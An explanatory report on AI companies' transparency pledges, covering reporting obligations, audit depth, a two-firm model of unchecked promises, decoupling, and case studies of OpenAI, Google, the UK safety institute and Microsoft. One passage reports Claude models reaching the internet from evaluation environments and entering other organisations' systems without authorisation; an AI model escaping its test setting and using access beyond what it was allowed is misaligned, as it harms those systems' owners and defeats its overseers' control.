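# Transparency commitments in AI and technology ethics pledges: what companies must report and who checks it

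## What does a company promise when it pledges transparency, and what would verify it?

Transparency commitments are promises by companies to tell others how they handle the risks of what they build. AI companies have signed several since 2023, mostly at the urging of governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, sixteen developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of a list of safety commitments. The full list is in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). What could a reader have checked a year later to see whether the companies had kept their transparency promise?

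The main promise an outsider could check was each company's agreement to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will measure and limit severe risks from its models. The deadline was the next summit, in France, so anyone could check whether the document was online by then. The rest is much harder to check. The companies agreed to post an update if their approach changed, but they accepted no date or set format for any later report. They named nobody to check what they published and set no penalty for breaking their promises. They also kept the right to withhold anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company makes that judgment itself, because nobody else has been assigned to do it.

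The Seoul commitments are a pledge, meaning a public promise about future conduct that no law requires a company to make. The signers are the companies that formally signed it. A company that only helped draft the pledge or issued a press release welcoming it is not a signer and has made no promise.

### Promising, reporting and checking

A company can promise to behave in a certain way, promise to report on how it has behaved, and let someone else check the report. It can easily do one of these without the others, though people often confuse them.

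Take a common promise: "we test our models before release." In the Seoul version, signers agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models (roughly, general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day) before deploying them. A company that promises this and nothing more may well keep its word. It could test every model for months, never publish a line about it, and still have done everything it said it would. Of the eight promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, only the one on public reporting committed them to publishing such information, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

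A company that promises to report takes on a reporting obligation, which is a duty to tell a named audience at stated times what it has done. Laws can also create this duty. A disclosure is any information the company releases, whether or not it had to. Developers usually disclose their testing in a system card, a report on one model's tests, limits and safeguards that is normally published with the model.

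Verification here means that someone outside the company checks whether its report matches what it does, so even careful internal review doesn't count.

### What a complete reporting obligation contains

A complete reporting obligation specifies what the company must report, to whom, how often, in what form, and what happens if the report is late or false. For the testing promise, the company might report the tests, the model version tested, and the results, including the bad ones.

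Who receives a company's reports matters because a user, an employee, a government agency and a board of directors can do very different things with the same document. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to assess them independently, and a board committee to receive everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signers said they wanted to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the only reports described in Webindia123's detailed account of the text, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), go to the board.

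Under other arrangements, companies report to the government instead of the public. In August 2026, leading AI companies accepted a voluntary framework that lets the US government review frontier models. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so the public can't see the rules or how a model fared under them.

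A pledge can set deadlines for some steps and leave them out for others. The September accord had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*: an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January. The companies also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by 31 January. There is still no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could hire its auditor on time and receive the first finding in 2029 without missing a deadline.

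Wang and colleagues suggest that signers publish a transparency report six months after signing, describing what they did for each commitment. This format makes gaps easier to see, because readers will notice an empty heading sooner than a paragraph missing from a long PDF.

The September accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, so in practice a company that breaches it risks little beyond its reputation. Late and false reports also need different treatment, because anyone can spot a late report if there is a due date, but hardly anyone can spot a false one just by reading it. A penalty for false reporting therefore has little effect unless someone is assigned to check the reports.

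A complete obligation on testing might require the company to publish, within thirty days of every release, the tests it ran, the model version it tested, and all the results. The company would also give an unredacted copy to its board and to a named agency, and show the staff who did the testing what it had published. If the report was late or wrong, the company would withdraw the model until it had published or corrected the report. The Seoul commitments contain no obligation close to this one.

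### From the company's word to a legal inspection

The weakest evidence that a company tests its models is its own statement that it does. Strictly speaking, this isn't verification, because nobody else has checked. A reader of a system card can still compare the company's claims with its earlier ones, and a specific claim is useful because an employee or a journalist can contradict it. But the people making the claim work for a company that wants to release the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. A company can publish its statement without disclosing that this has happened.

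An outsider can do somewhat better by reading everything the company has published. Wang and colleagues turned the White House promises into thirty yes-or-no questions, three of them about red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails). They collected what the companies had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever the documents were enough to show that a company had done what it promised. A zero meant that they had found no adequate document, and they caution that a company might keep its promise without publishing proof, sometimes for decent reasons such as security.

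A company could also have earned a point by making up an account of its testing, because a point required only that the published account be good enough. So an outside reader can catch a missing system card, or one that doesn't fit the company's own safety framework, but will usually miss a false one.

Sometimes press reports reveal whether companies are keeping a pledge. Four major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain to open their systems to testing before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

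In an audit, outside assessors with access to a company's internal records, staff or systems check the company against a stated standard and issue a written finding. They may come for a few weeks, or they may be embedded in the company with access close to an employee's. How much they can find out depends largely on how much they have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that carry out such assessments, sort audits into four levels on roughly this basis.

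At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They query several versions of it through a software interface, run their own tests for dangerous abilities, read what the company gives them and interview some key staff. This costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, though the estimate is very uncertain. Such auditors would probably notice if the company had no record of any testing, or if the model readily wrote working attack code. They probably wouldn't notice if staff had cut short the tests described in the records, because they mostly take the company's word for what it did.

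The next level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described. They read release checklists and decision records, ask staff in several departments how decisions really get made, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This seems to be the lowest level at which an outsider could honestly write that the company tested this model before release. Auditors could still miss a model nobody mentioned to them, or a careful fraud, since they assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

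The upper two levels are designed to detect deception by the company. Auditors would stay for years, have access to the whole company, and track its computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. In January 2026 the authors judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible for now, but they thought both might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

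Even with deeper access to a single model, an accurate audit of that model can give a false picture of the company as a whole. A developer has many models at any one time, including variants for particular customers, research versions, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors might confirm that the flagship model went through every test while an internal one went through none. Or, a month after testing and releasing a model, the company might loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool, so that people are using a system it never tested. The claim "We test our models before release" would still be true, in a way. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover the whole company and that findings should expire when the facts behind them change.

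Inspection by a regulator with legal powers is the strongest check, chiefly because the company can't decline it. Auditors need the company's agreement. AI developers usually grant them inside access under private contracts, and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. If a company refuses to show auditors its test logs, they can do little more than record the refusal and draw an unfavourable conclusion. Where the law allows, an inspector can demand the logs, arrive unannounced and penalise a company that has lied. Inspectors are therefore better placed to find tests that a company ran but left out of its report, or reported but never ran. Regulators already operate their own test environments for food, medical devices and car emissions.

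But even an inspector with legal power has to know that a model exists before asking for its test logs. The tools that could rule out a hidden model, such as tamper-evident records of computing use, are no more ready for governments than for private auditors. Brundage and colleagues expect the highest level of assurance to need government involvement, but they would not rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility.

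### Policy, activity and outcome

A report can pass all of these checks and still leave out what most people want to know, depending on whether it covers policies, activities or outcomes. A company discloses a policy when it publishes a safety framework that requires tests before every release. It discloses an activity when it lists in a system card the tests it ran and the weeks its staff spent on them. It discloses an outcome when it reports whether the tests changed anything or what the model did once people were using it.

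A company could publish its full framework and a system card describing sixty tests over eight weeks, and an auditor could confirm that both are accurate. Readers still couldn't tell from these documents whether a failed test had ever delayed a release, whether the tests were too easy, or how often the safeguards failed in the six months after launch. The company would have reported completely on its policy and activity, but no amount of detail about these would establish the outcome, which is how the model behaves and affects people.

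A test score is the outcome of a test but only a prediction about the world, and readers need to know a good deal to judge how well that prediction will hold. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation, or shows whether its conclusions generalise or whether someone softened or withheld bad findings.

Some recent incidents show that a company can carry out the activity it promised and still get a bad outcome. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own, Mascellino notes. The companies were doing the testing they had promised, and an accurate report on their testing policy and the number of tests they ran could have omitted these incidents,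 which became known only through a different kind of disclosure, the incident report.

Companies have ordinary reasons to prefer reporting on policy and activity rather than outcomes. They control their policies and activities, which are largely settled by release day, whereas outcomes come later and depend partly on other people. Still, a company could count and report some outcomes, such as how many releases it delayed or changed after a failed test, or how many serious incidents followed each launch.

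It is harder to establish whether the pledge itself made any difference. Wang and colleagues want signers to make clear whether they acted differently than they would have without the pledge. A company that was already testing its models before it signed can give a true and detailed account of a full year of testing even if the pledge changed nothing.

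## Why can a company sign a pledge and act differently in private?

A company that signs a pledge gets much of the benefit that day, through press coverage, a seat at the summit and goodwill from ministers. The work of keeping the promise comes later, mostly out of public view. Whether the company keeps its word depends partly on how likely anyone is to notice if it doesn't.

### A model with two firms

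Suppose a government invites two AI companies, A and B, to promise that they will test every model for dangerous abilities before release. Signing earns either firm a better reputation, worth 5 (the units don't matter). Firm A already has a testing team, so keeping the promise costs it 3. Firm B would have to build a team and delay its products, which would cost 10. A firm that signs and then breaks the promise avoids that cost but loses 40 if someone catches it. A firm that doesn't sign gets 0.

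If outsiders catch a breach 5% of the time, a firm that breaks its promise expects to lose 5% of 40, or 2, which leaves an expected net gain of 3. Both firms then do best by signing and breaking the promise, even though A would still gain 2 by keeping it. If outsiders catch a breach 25% of the time, the expected loss is 10, and breaking the promise leaves either firm 5 worse off than not signing. A then signs and keeps the promise, and B doesn't sign.

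| | A, 5% caught | B, 5% caught | A, 25% caught | B, 25% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign and keep | 2 | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| Sign and break | 3 | 3 | −5 | −5 |

When breaches are rarely detected, a customer who wants to buy from the more careful of the two firms can't identify it from the list of signers. King and Lenox reported in 2000 that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's pledge, cut their pollution no faster than other firms. When the chance of detection is 25%, customers can learn something from a signature, because only a firm that can keep the promise cheaply will sign.

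Checking also reduces the number of signers from two to one. It leaves both firms worse off, with A's gain falling from 3 to 2 and B's from 3 to 0, so neither has much reason to ask for checks. A government that measures success by the number of signatures will be tempted not to insist on them. But if the aim is to get models tested, the pledge with one signer is better, because that firm keeps its promise, while neither firm does without checks.

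Weak checks help a little. A starts to keep its promise when the chance of being caught passes 7.5%, and B stops signing when it passes 12.5%. At 10%, A keeps its promise while B signs and breaks its own, so conduct improves but the list of signers is still misleading.

The value of a signature is fixed in the model. This favours the firms, because an audience that knew nobody was checking should give no credit for signing, and a false signature would then gain a firm nothing. Companies do sign unchecked pledges, so either their audiences are less sceptical than that or governments reward signing. A signature that people trusted might also be worth more than 5. If it were worth 12 and outsiders caught 30% of breaches, even B would do best to sign and keep its word.

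The size of the loss, 40, matters just as much as the chance of exposure. If an exposed firm lost only 10, then even with a 25% chance of exposure, a firm that broke its promise would come out 2.5 ahead on average, and A would go back to breaking its promise.

### Why a report doesn't help by itself

Suppose the pledge also requires each firm to publish a yearly report on whether it tested its models, and that outsiders again catch 5% of breaches. Firm B has tested nothing. If it admits this, it loses 40 for certain and ends up at −35. If it claims it tested everything and nobody checks the report, its chance of being caught is still 5%, and it still expects to gain 3. So B writes a false report, and the public now has both a pledge and a report that wrongly suggest B tests its models.

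The result changes if someone examines the reports. If an outside checker spots a false report 20% of the time, the overall chance of being caught rises to 24%. Breaking the promise then leaves a firm with −4.6, and the firms behave almost exactly as they did at 25%.

A heavy penalty for false reports could have the same effect as detecting more of them, but it would have to be very heavy. If only 5% of false reports were detected, the extra penalty would have to exceed 20 before A kept its promise, and 60 before B declined to sign. A firm that had already broken its promise would confess only if the extra penalty for lying were above 760. This is a good argument for punishing companies that admit a breach less than those that hide one.

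An unchecked report may still slightly raise the odds that a company is caught breaking its pledge, but only if an employee or a journalist knows the report is false and can safely say so.

### Decoupling

In a real company, the people who sign a pledge rarely do the work it describes. The model leaves this out because it treats each firm as a single person deciding whether to keep a promise. Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice "decoupling". *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, is the classic account.

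Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many policies and offices because the outside world expects a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation without them would lose legitimacy, and with it money and support. But these policies often get in the way of the work or contradict each other, so the organisation keeps them on paper and lets its staff do what the work requires. People inside and outside assume good faith. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to keep close inspection to a minimum because it would expose the mismatch between policy and practice.

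A company can act against its pledge without anyone lying. A policy chief can sincerely sign a testing pledge while a product manager who has never read it sets a launch date that leaves a week for the tests. Something close to this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch.

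Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that even an organisation that carries out its policy faithfully can achieve little, because the policy is only weakly connected to its intended result. They called this means–ends decoupling, and argued that it becomes more common as outsiders demand more accountability. An organisation that must show it has implemented a policy will usually implement it, and hire people to measure and document the work.

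A company that must report on its testing may well build a large, well-documented testing programme that never changes a release. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. He also said that outsiders don't know what companies test for when they attack their own models, or what they find, so his judgment is partly a guess.

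### Promises that no conduct can breach

A company can also avoid breaking a pledge by making it vague. In the 2023 White House pledge, companies promised incentives for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems. Most companies do this with a "bug bounty", a payment for each flaw. A year later, Google, Microsoft and Meta all had programmes that technically met the promise but excluded key safety problems such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a bounty that excluded many problems with models arguably complied with the pledge.

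In the model, a vaguely worded promise requires almost nothing of the company that makes it. Firm B can sign, change nothing and truthfully say that it kept its word. Better checking makes no difference, because even an auditor with access to every record could only confirm that the company had complied.

Sometimes a pledge's wording is fairly clear, but the company decides when it applies. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That may be a fair reading, but no outsider had the authority to reject it.

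Some vagueness is hard to avoid. Nobody drafting a pledge in 2023 could have listed the tests that would matter in 2026, and a precise promise to run outdated tests would be of little use. But drafters can leave the choice of tests open and still specify when the report is due and who decides whether the pledge covers a model.

### Why silence doesn't give a company away

According to a well-known argument in economics, none of this should matter much, because people can infer from a company's silence that it is hiding bad news. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each develop a version of this argument.

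Suppose four firms have safety records that deserve scores of 100, 70, 40 and 10, and each can either publish proof of its score or say nothing. If all four said nothing, customers would expect the average, 55, from each, so the firms at 100 and 70 would gain by publishing. Customers would then expect 25 from the two silent firms, so the firm at 40 would publish too. Only the firm at 10 would stay silent, and customers could infer its score from that. If this reasoning is right, reporting doesn't need to be mandatory, because all but the worst firms will report voluntarily.

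The argument assumes that a firm can withhold its score but can't fake it. If nobody verifies the scores, the firm at 10 publishes a claim of 100. The argument also assumes that publishing is free. If it costs each firm 20, perhaps because rivals learn something useful, the firms at 100 and 70 still publish. The firm at 40 would be left with 20 if it published, but customers expect 25 from a silent firm, so it stays silent like the firm at 10, and customers can't tell the two apart.

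AI companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Details of a test for bioweapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon, and the Seoul commitments explicitly let signers withhold such information. A company may also have nothing to publish because it never ran the test. Silence counts against a company with its customers only if they notice it and assume the worst, and many customers have never heard of a system card.

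A due date for reports repairs part of the argument, because it takes away most of the innocent explanations for a missing one.

### Can a pledge bind a company without checks?

The model leaves out two ways an unchecked pledge might change what a company does. It can help employees who already wanted the company to do what it pledged. A safety researcher who asks for two more weeks of testing has a stronger case if the chief executive has publicly promised testing, because refusing would break that promise. A pledge also gives critics something specific to quote. A report that Google failed to publish something it had promised is more newsworthy than an opinion that Google should publish more.

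At a 5% chance of being caught, firm A gains 3 by breaking its promise and 2 by keeping it. The difference is only 1, so a few angry meetings or one resignation might be enough to make it keep the promise. For firm B the difference is 8, so its safety staff would need far more power to do the same, although firm B wouldn't sign at all if it expected to lose more than 3 in a fight with them. Unchecked pledges can therefore probably hold a company to something it was already close to doing, but are much less likely to hold it to something expensive, where a pledge would be most useful.

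Employees and critics can expose a company that breaks its pledge only if they know what it is doing. Employees often know but may not be free to talk, and critics, who can speak openly, usually know only what the company has published.

In each of the four cases below, someone noticed that a company had broken its promise. The cases can therefore show how broken promises come to light, but not how often companies break them unnoticed.

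### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power ("compute") it had obtained by then to the problem over the next four years. It called the team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

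Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed each quarter, and leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets.

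One source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Staff who wanted to argue that the company was behind had no schedule to point to.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked him for his work. They wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach that put more emphasis on testing models under development.

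The public learned of the gap through a leak to a journalist and a public resignation. All six sources stayed anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs and others because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the equity of staff who criticised it. Their consistent accounts, together with Leike's on the record, are good evidence that the team didn't get the computing power.

They are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as worded. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that becomes a smaller share of its total as it buys more chips. It promised this computing power to a research problem over four years, ending in July 2027. In theory, OpenAI could still meet the promise through other teams, or may have met it already. A short annual report of the chip-hours spent on the problem would settle the question, but the promise didn't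 include one.

This case is also evidence against the hope that a pledge will give a company's own staff more influence. The team had a public promise of a specific number and a company cofounder to argue its case, but it still lost the argument about chips quarter after quarter.

### Pre-release testing in Britain

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let British officials test their latest models before release. In June Sunak announced the deal as "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The government and the companies had negotiated this phrase without settling what it meant, and a team in Downing Street was still trying to work that out.

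British officials asked for the models' weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), but the companies refused. The two sides settled on testing the models over a connection to the companies' computers. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information.

At the Bletchley summit that November, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that governments and AI companies had reached "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is worded much more cautiously. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. They agreed that testing should take place before and after deployment, and that governments were responsible for seeing that outside evaluations happened. The text does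 not require a company to hand over any particular model by any particular time. News stories have often described Bletchley as a promise by the companies, and Sunak presented it that way, but it would be hard to show from the text that a company had broken one.

The companies' conduct has been mixed. In April 2024, about six months after the summit, Politico reported that three of four developers had yet to give access. By that November the institute had evaluated 16 models, according to its leaders (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). TIME found that it had tested at least three frontier models among these before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned the tests in the documents they published at release, which gave outsiders some evidence that the arrangement was working.

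In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, to approved partners only, without first giving it to the institute. Anthropic had given it to comparable American organisations. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That can't be quite right, because Google has said that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in March 2025. It is also a problem that few people seem able to keep track of which models the institute receives before launch.

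Anthropic gave no public explanation. A British government spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few days earlier. So this may have been a single decision about one model.

Journalists exposed these gaps, though the institute knew which models it had received. The institute has reason to keep quiet because it can't force companies to cooperate. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that it wanted to preserve its relationships with them, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". In January 2026, a member of parliament asked the government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their newest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can test, citing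 commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

An outsider therefore can't conclude from a company's silence about British testing that no testing took place. In the model's terms, the only observer who could reliably detect a breach has more or less promised not to disclose it.

### Google's late model card

At the White House in 2023, Google promised to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for every major new model more powerful than the existing ones. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at Seoul in 2024. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it advertised the model as ahead of its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no report with it.

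Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the missing documentation on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had told them a week earlier that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". It published a short model card (another name for a system card) 22 days after the release, but didn't publish detailed test results until 28 April, in a 17-page document. The results showed "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though Google judged them not yet dangerous.

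Google said at the time that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company releases such versions in a limited way to collect feedback, and publishes a model card when the finished product comes out. But this release does not seem to have been limited, because days earlier Google had given the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, as TIME reported that August.

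In late August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, makes the same case. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK institute. When TIME asked about the timing, Google said the institute had received the model only after release. It also named three outside testers it had left out of the April document.

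Google had promised to publish a document, so journalists could see that it was missing without needing a leak. This is how a reporting obligation should work. Of these cases, this one is probably the best evidence that a pledge can give critics something to use, because the lawmakers could quote Google's own commitment to report publicly.

But Google had a defence, because none of the promises at issue set a number of days or defined what counted as a release. So the letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timeline. A late report also doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. Google said from the start that it had run them, and nothing in the later documents contradicts this.

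The date on which the UK institute got the model may matter more to the public than the date of the model card, and it came out only because a journalist asked. Google also seems to have suffered little from the exposure beyond some bad press, far less than the loss of 40 in the model. Google may have behaved better later. The question in parliament in January 2026 presupposed that it had given the institute Gemini 3 before release, though nothing links that decision to the letter.

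### Microsoft's reviews of Israeli military use

Microsoft has made public human rights commitments, and its terms of service forbid customers to use its cloud for harm or for mass surveillance of civilians. During the war in Gaza, employees and reporters asked whether the Israeli military was using it in these ways.

In May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged that it had sold AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war, as Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported for the Associated Press. In a statement published at the same time, Microsoft (2025) said that it had carried out an internal review and that an outside firm, which it didn't name, had done further fact-finding. It said the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry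 had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other providers' clouds.

On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Insiders described the scale as "a million calls an hour", according to The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers*. The report drew on leaked documents and interviews with Israeli and Microsoft sources, and suggested that Microsoft engineers had worked closely with Israeli intelligence on the system. Microsoft insisted it had "no information" about the surveillance.

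Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the ministry. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology*, identified the unit as Unit 8200. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, confirmed that Covington had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

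Within months, a leak and a newspaper report exposed what a review with outside help had missed. The recordings were in Microsoft's own data centres, so the blind spots it listed in May, the customer's own servers and rivals' clouds, don't explain the failure. For privacy reasons, the second review never opened the customer's files and relied on Microsoft's business records, which the company had held all along. The difference was presumably that the investigators now had a precise allegation to test. The May review had started from broader concerns about targeting and harm, and such a general search can easily miss a large storage bill.

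Microsoft's leaders may not have known. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, met Unit 8200's commander in 2021, but the company says he attended only briefly and did not know what the data would contain. If that is true, this is decoupling much as Meyer and Rowan described it. Head office would have had a sincere policy while some of its engineers helped a customer do something at odds with it, and nobody responsible for enforcing the policy would have checked the engineers' work against it.

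The case also shows that exposure can change a company's behavior. Within two months of the Guardian's story, Microsoft had cut off services to a military customer, which it had found no reason to do in its own review. This may have had little effect on the surveillance, since press reports at the time suggested that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

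## What do the main AI pledges oblige their signers to report?

Between July 2023 and December 2026, AI companies signed or helped to write six well-known pledges, most of them looser than news stories suggest. In three, companies promise to tell the public something about how they handle the risks of their products. Only the White House accord of September 2026 requires an outsider to check a company's controls, and the results go to the company's board. None of the six carries a penalty. Loose wording has also made it hard for critics to prove a breach. OpenAI promised computing power but didn't commit to reporting how it used it. Google did promise reports, but gave no due date.

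### Public reports that nobody has to check

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024. Under the sixth promise, signers publish a report for every significant new model they release to the public. The report covers the safety tests they ran, the model's main limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and what happened when testers attacked it. The promise on testing also commits signers to describe their testing procedures in these reports. A company may leave out results on dangerous abilities if it judges that publishing them would be irresponsible.

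No later pledge has such an exact list of contents. A reader can check a system card against the list to see what is missing.

It is less clear which models need a report. The promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than the "current" frontier, which includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover nearly every major model of 2026. If it means the day of release, a company must report only when its new model is more powerful than everyone else's, so a developer in fourth place could go years without having to report. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it wasn't a frontier model, which resembles the second reading.

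The companies meant these promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such law, so the promises presumably still stand, although the president who obtained them has left office. The White House appointed nobody to monitor compliance, so outside researchers later scored the signers.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 set a deadline for one document, the safety framework, but are vaguer about everything else. They allow exceptions to public transparency, but signers should share the details they can't publish with trusted parties such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The company decides what is appropriate, so a government that receives confidential details can't easily tell whether they are complete.

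Signers also agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess a model's risks, judge the safety framework and check that the company follows it. A company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. That disclosure would still be useful, because an investor or a journalist could quote it.

The elections accord committed its signers to less reporting. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty companies, including TikTok and X as well as AI developers, agreed to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections, such as fake recordings of candidates and false information about how to vote. One of their eight commitments was to tell the public how they were dealing with such content. The accord's examples of how to do this include publishing a policy and giving updates on research into marking where content comes from. A company could meet the commitment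 by posting its policy, without disclosing how many fakes it had found or removed.

The elections accord didn't require a closing report, though one would have suited a pledge limited to a single election year. Neither the accord nor the Seoul commitments gave companies a common reporting form, but the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework later did.

### New Delhi: reports about the users

At the India summit in February 2026, foreign developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam voluntarily committed to contribute anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. They also committed to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings.

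Under the commitment on data, companies promise to report on how people use their products. A company could publish figures on how many accountants draft letters with its chatbot and still disclose nothing about its own safety tests. Outsiders would find the figures hard to check because only the company has the conversations behind them. When the Indian government announced the commitments, it gave no schedule for reporting, named no one to check the reports and specified no penalty.

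### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including a page for signatures, as Mascellino notes. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later lists name SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 promises, did not sign the accord.

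The first of the accord's four commitments, on internal controls, is the most detailed. Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models do what their developers intend) during training and after release. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Companies must also make sure their models don't hack into other systems. The other three commitments cover the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee that check these controls. The team and the committee must also see that the company fixes any problems.

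Webindia123's long account of the text quotes much of it. No commitment in that account requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or the committee's review, send them to the government, or show them to staff. Some companies may choose to publish them, but a company that shares them only with its board still complies.

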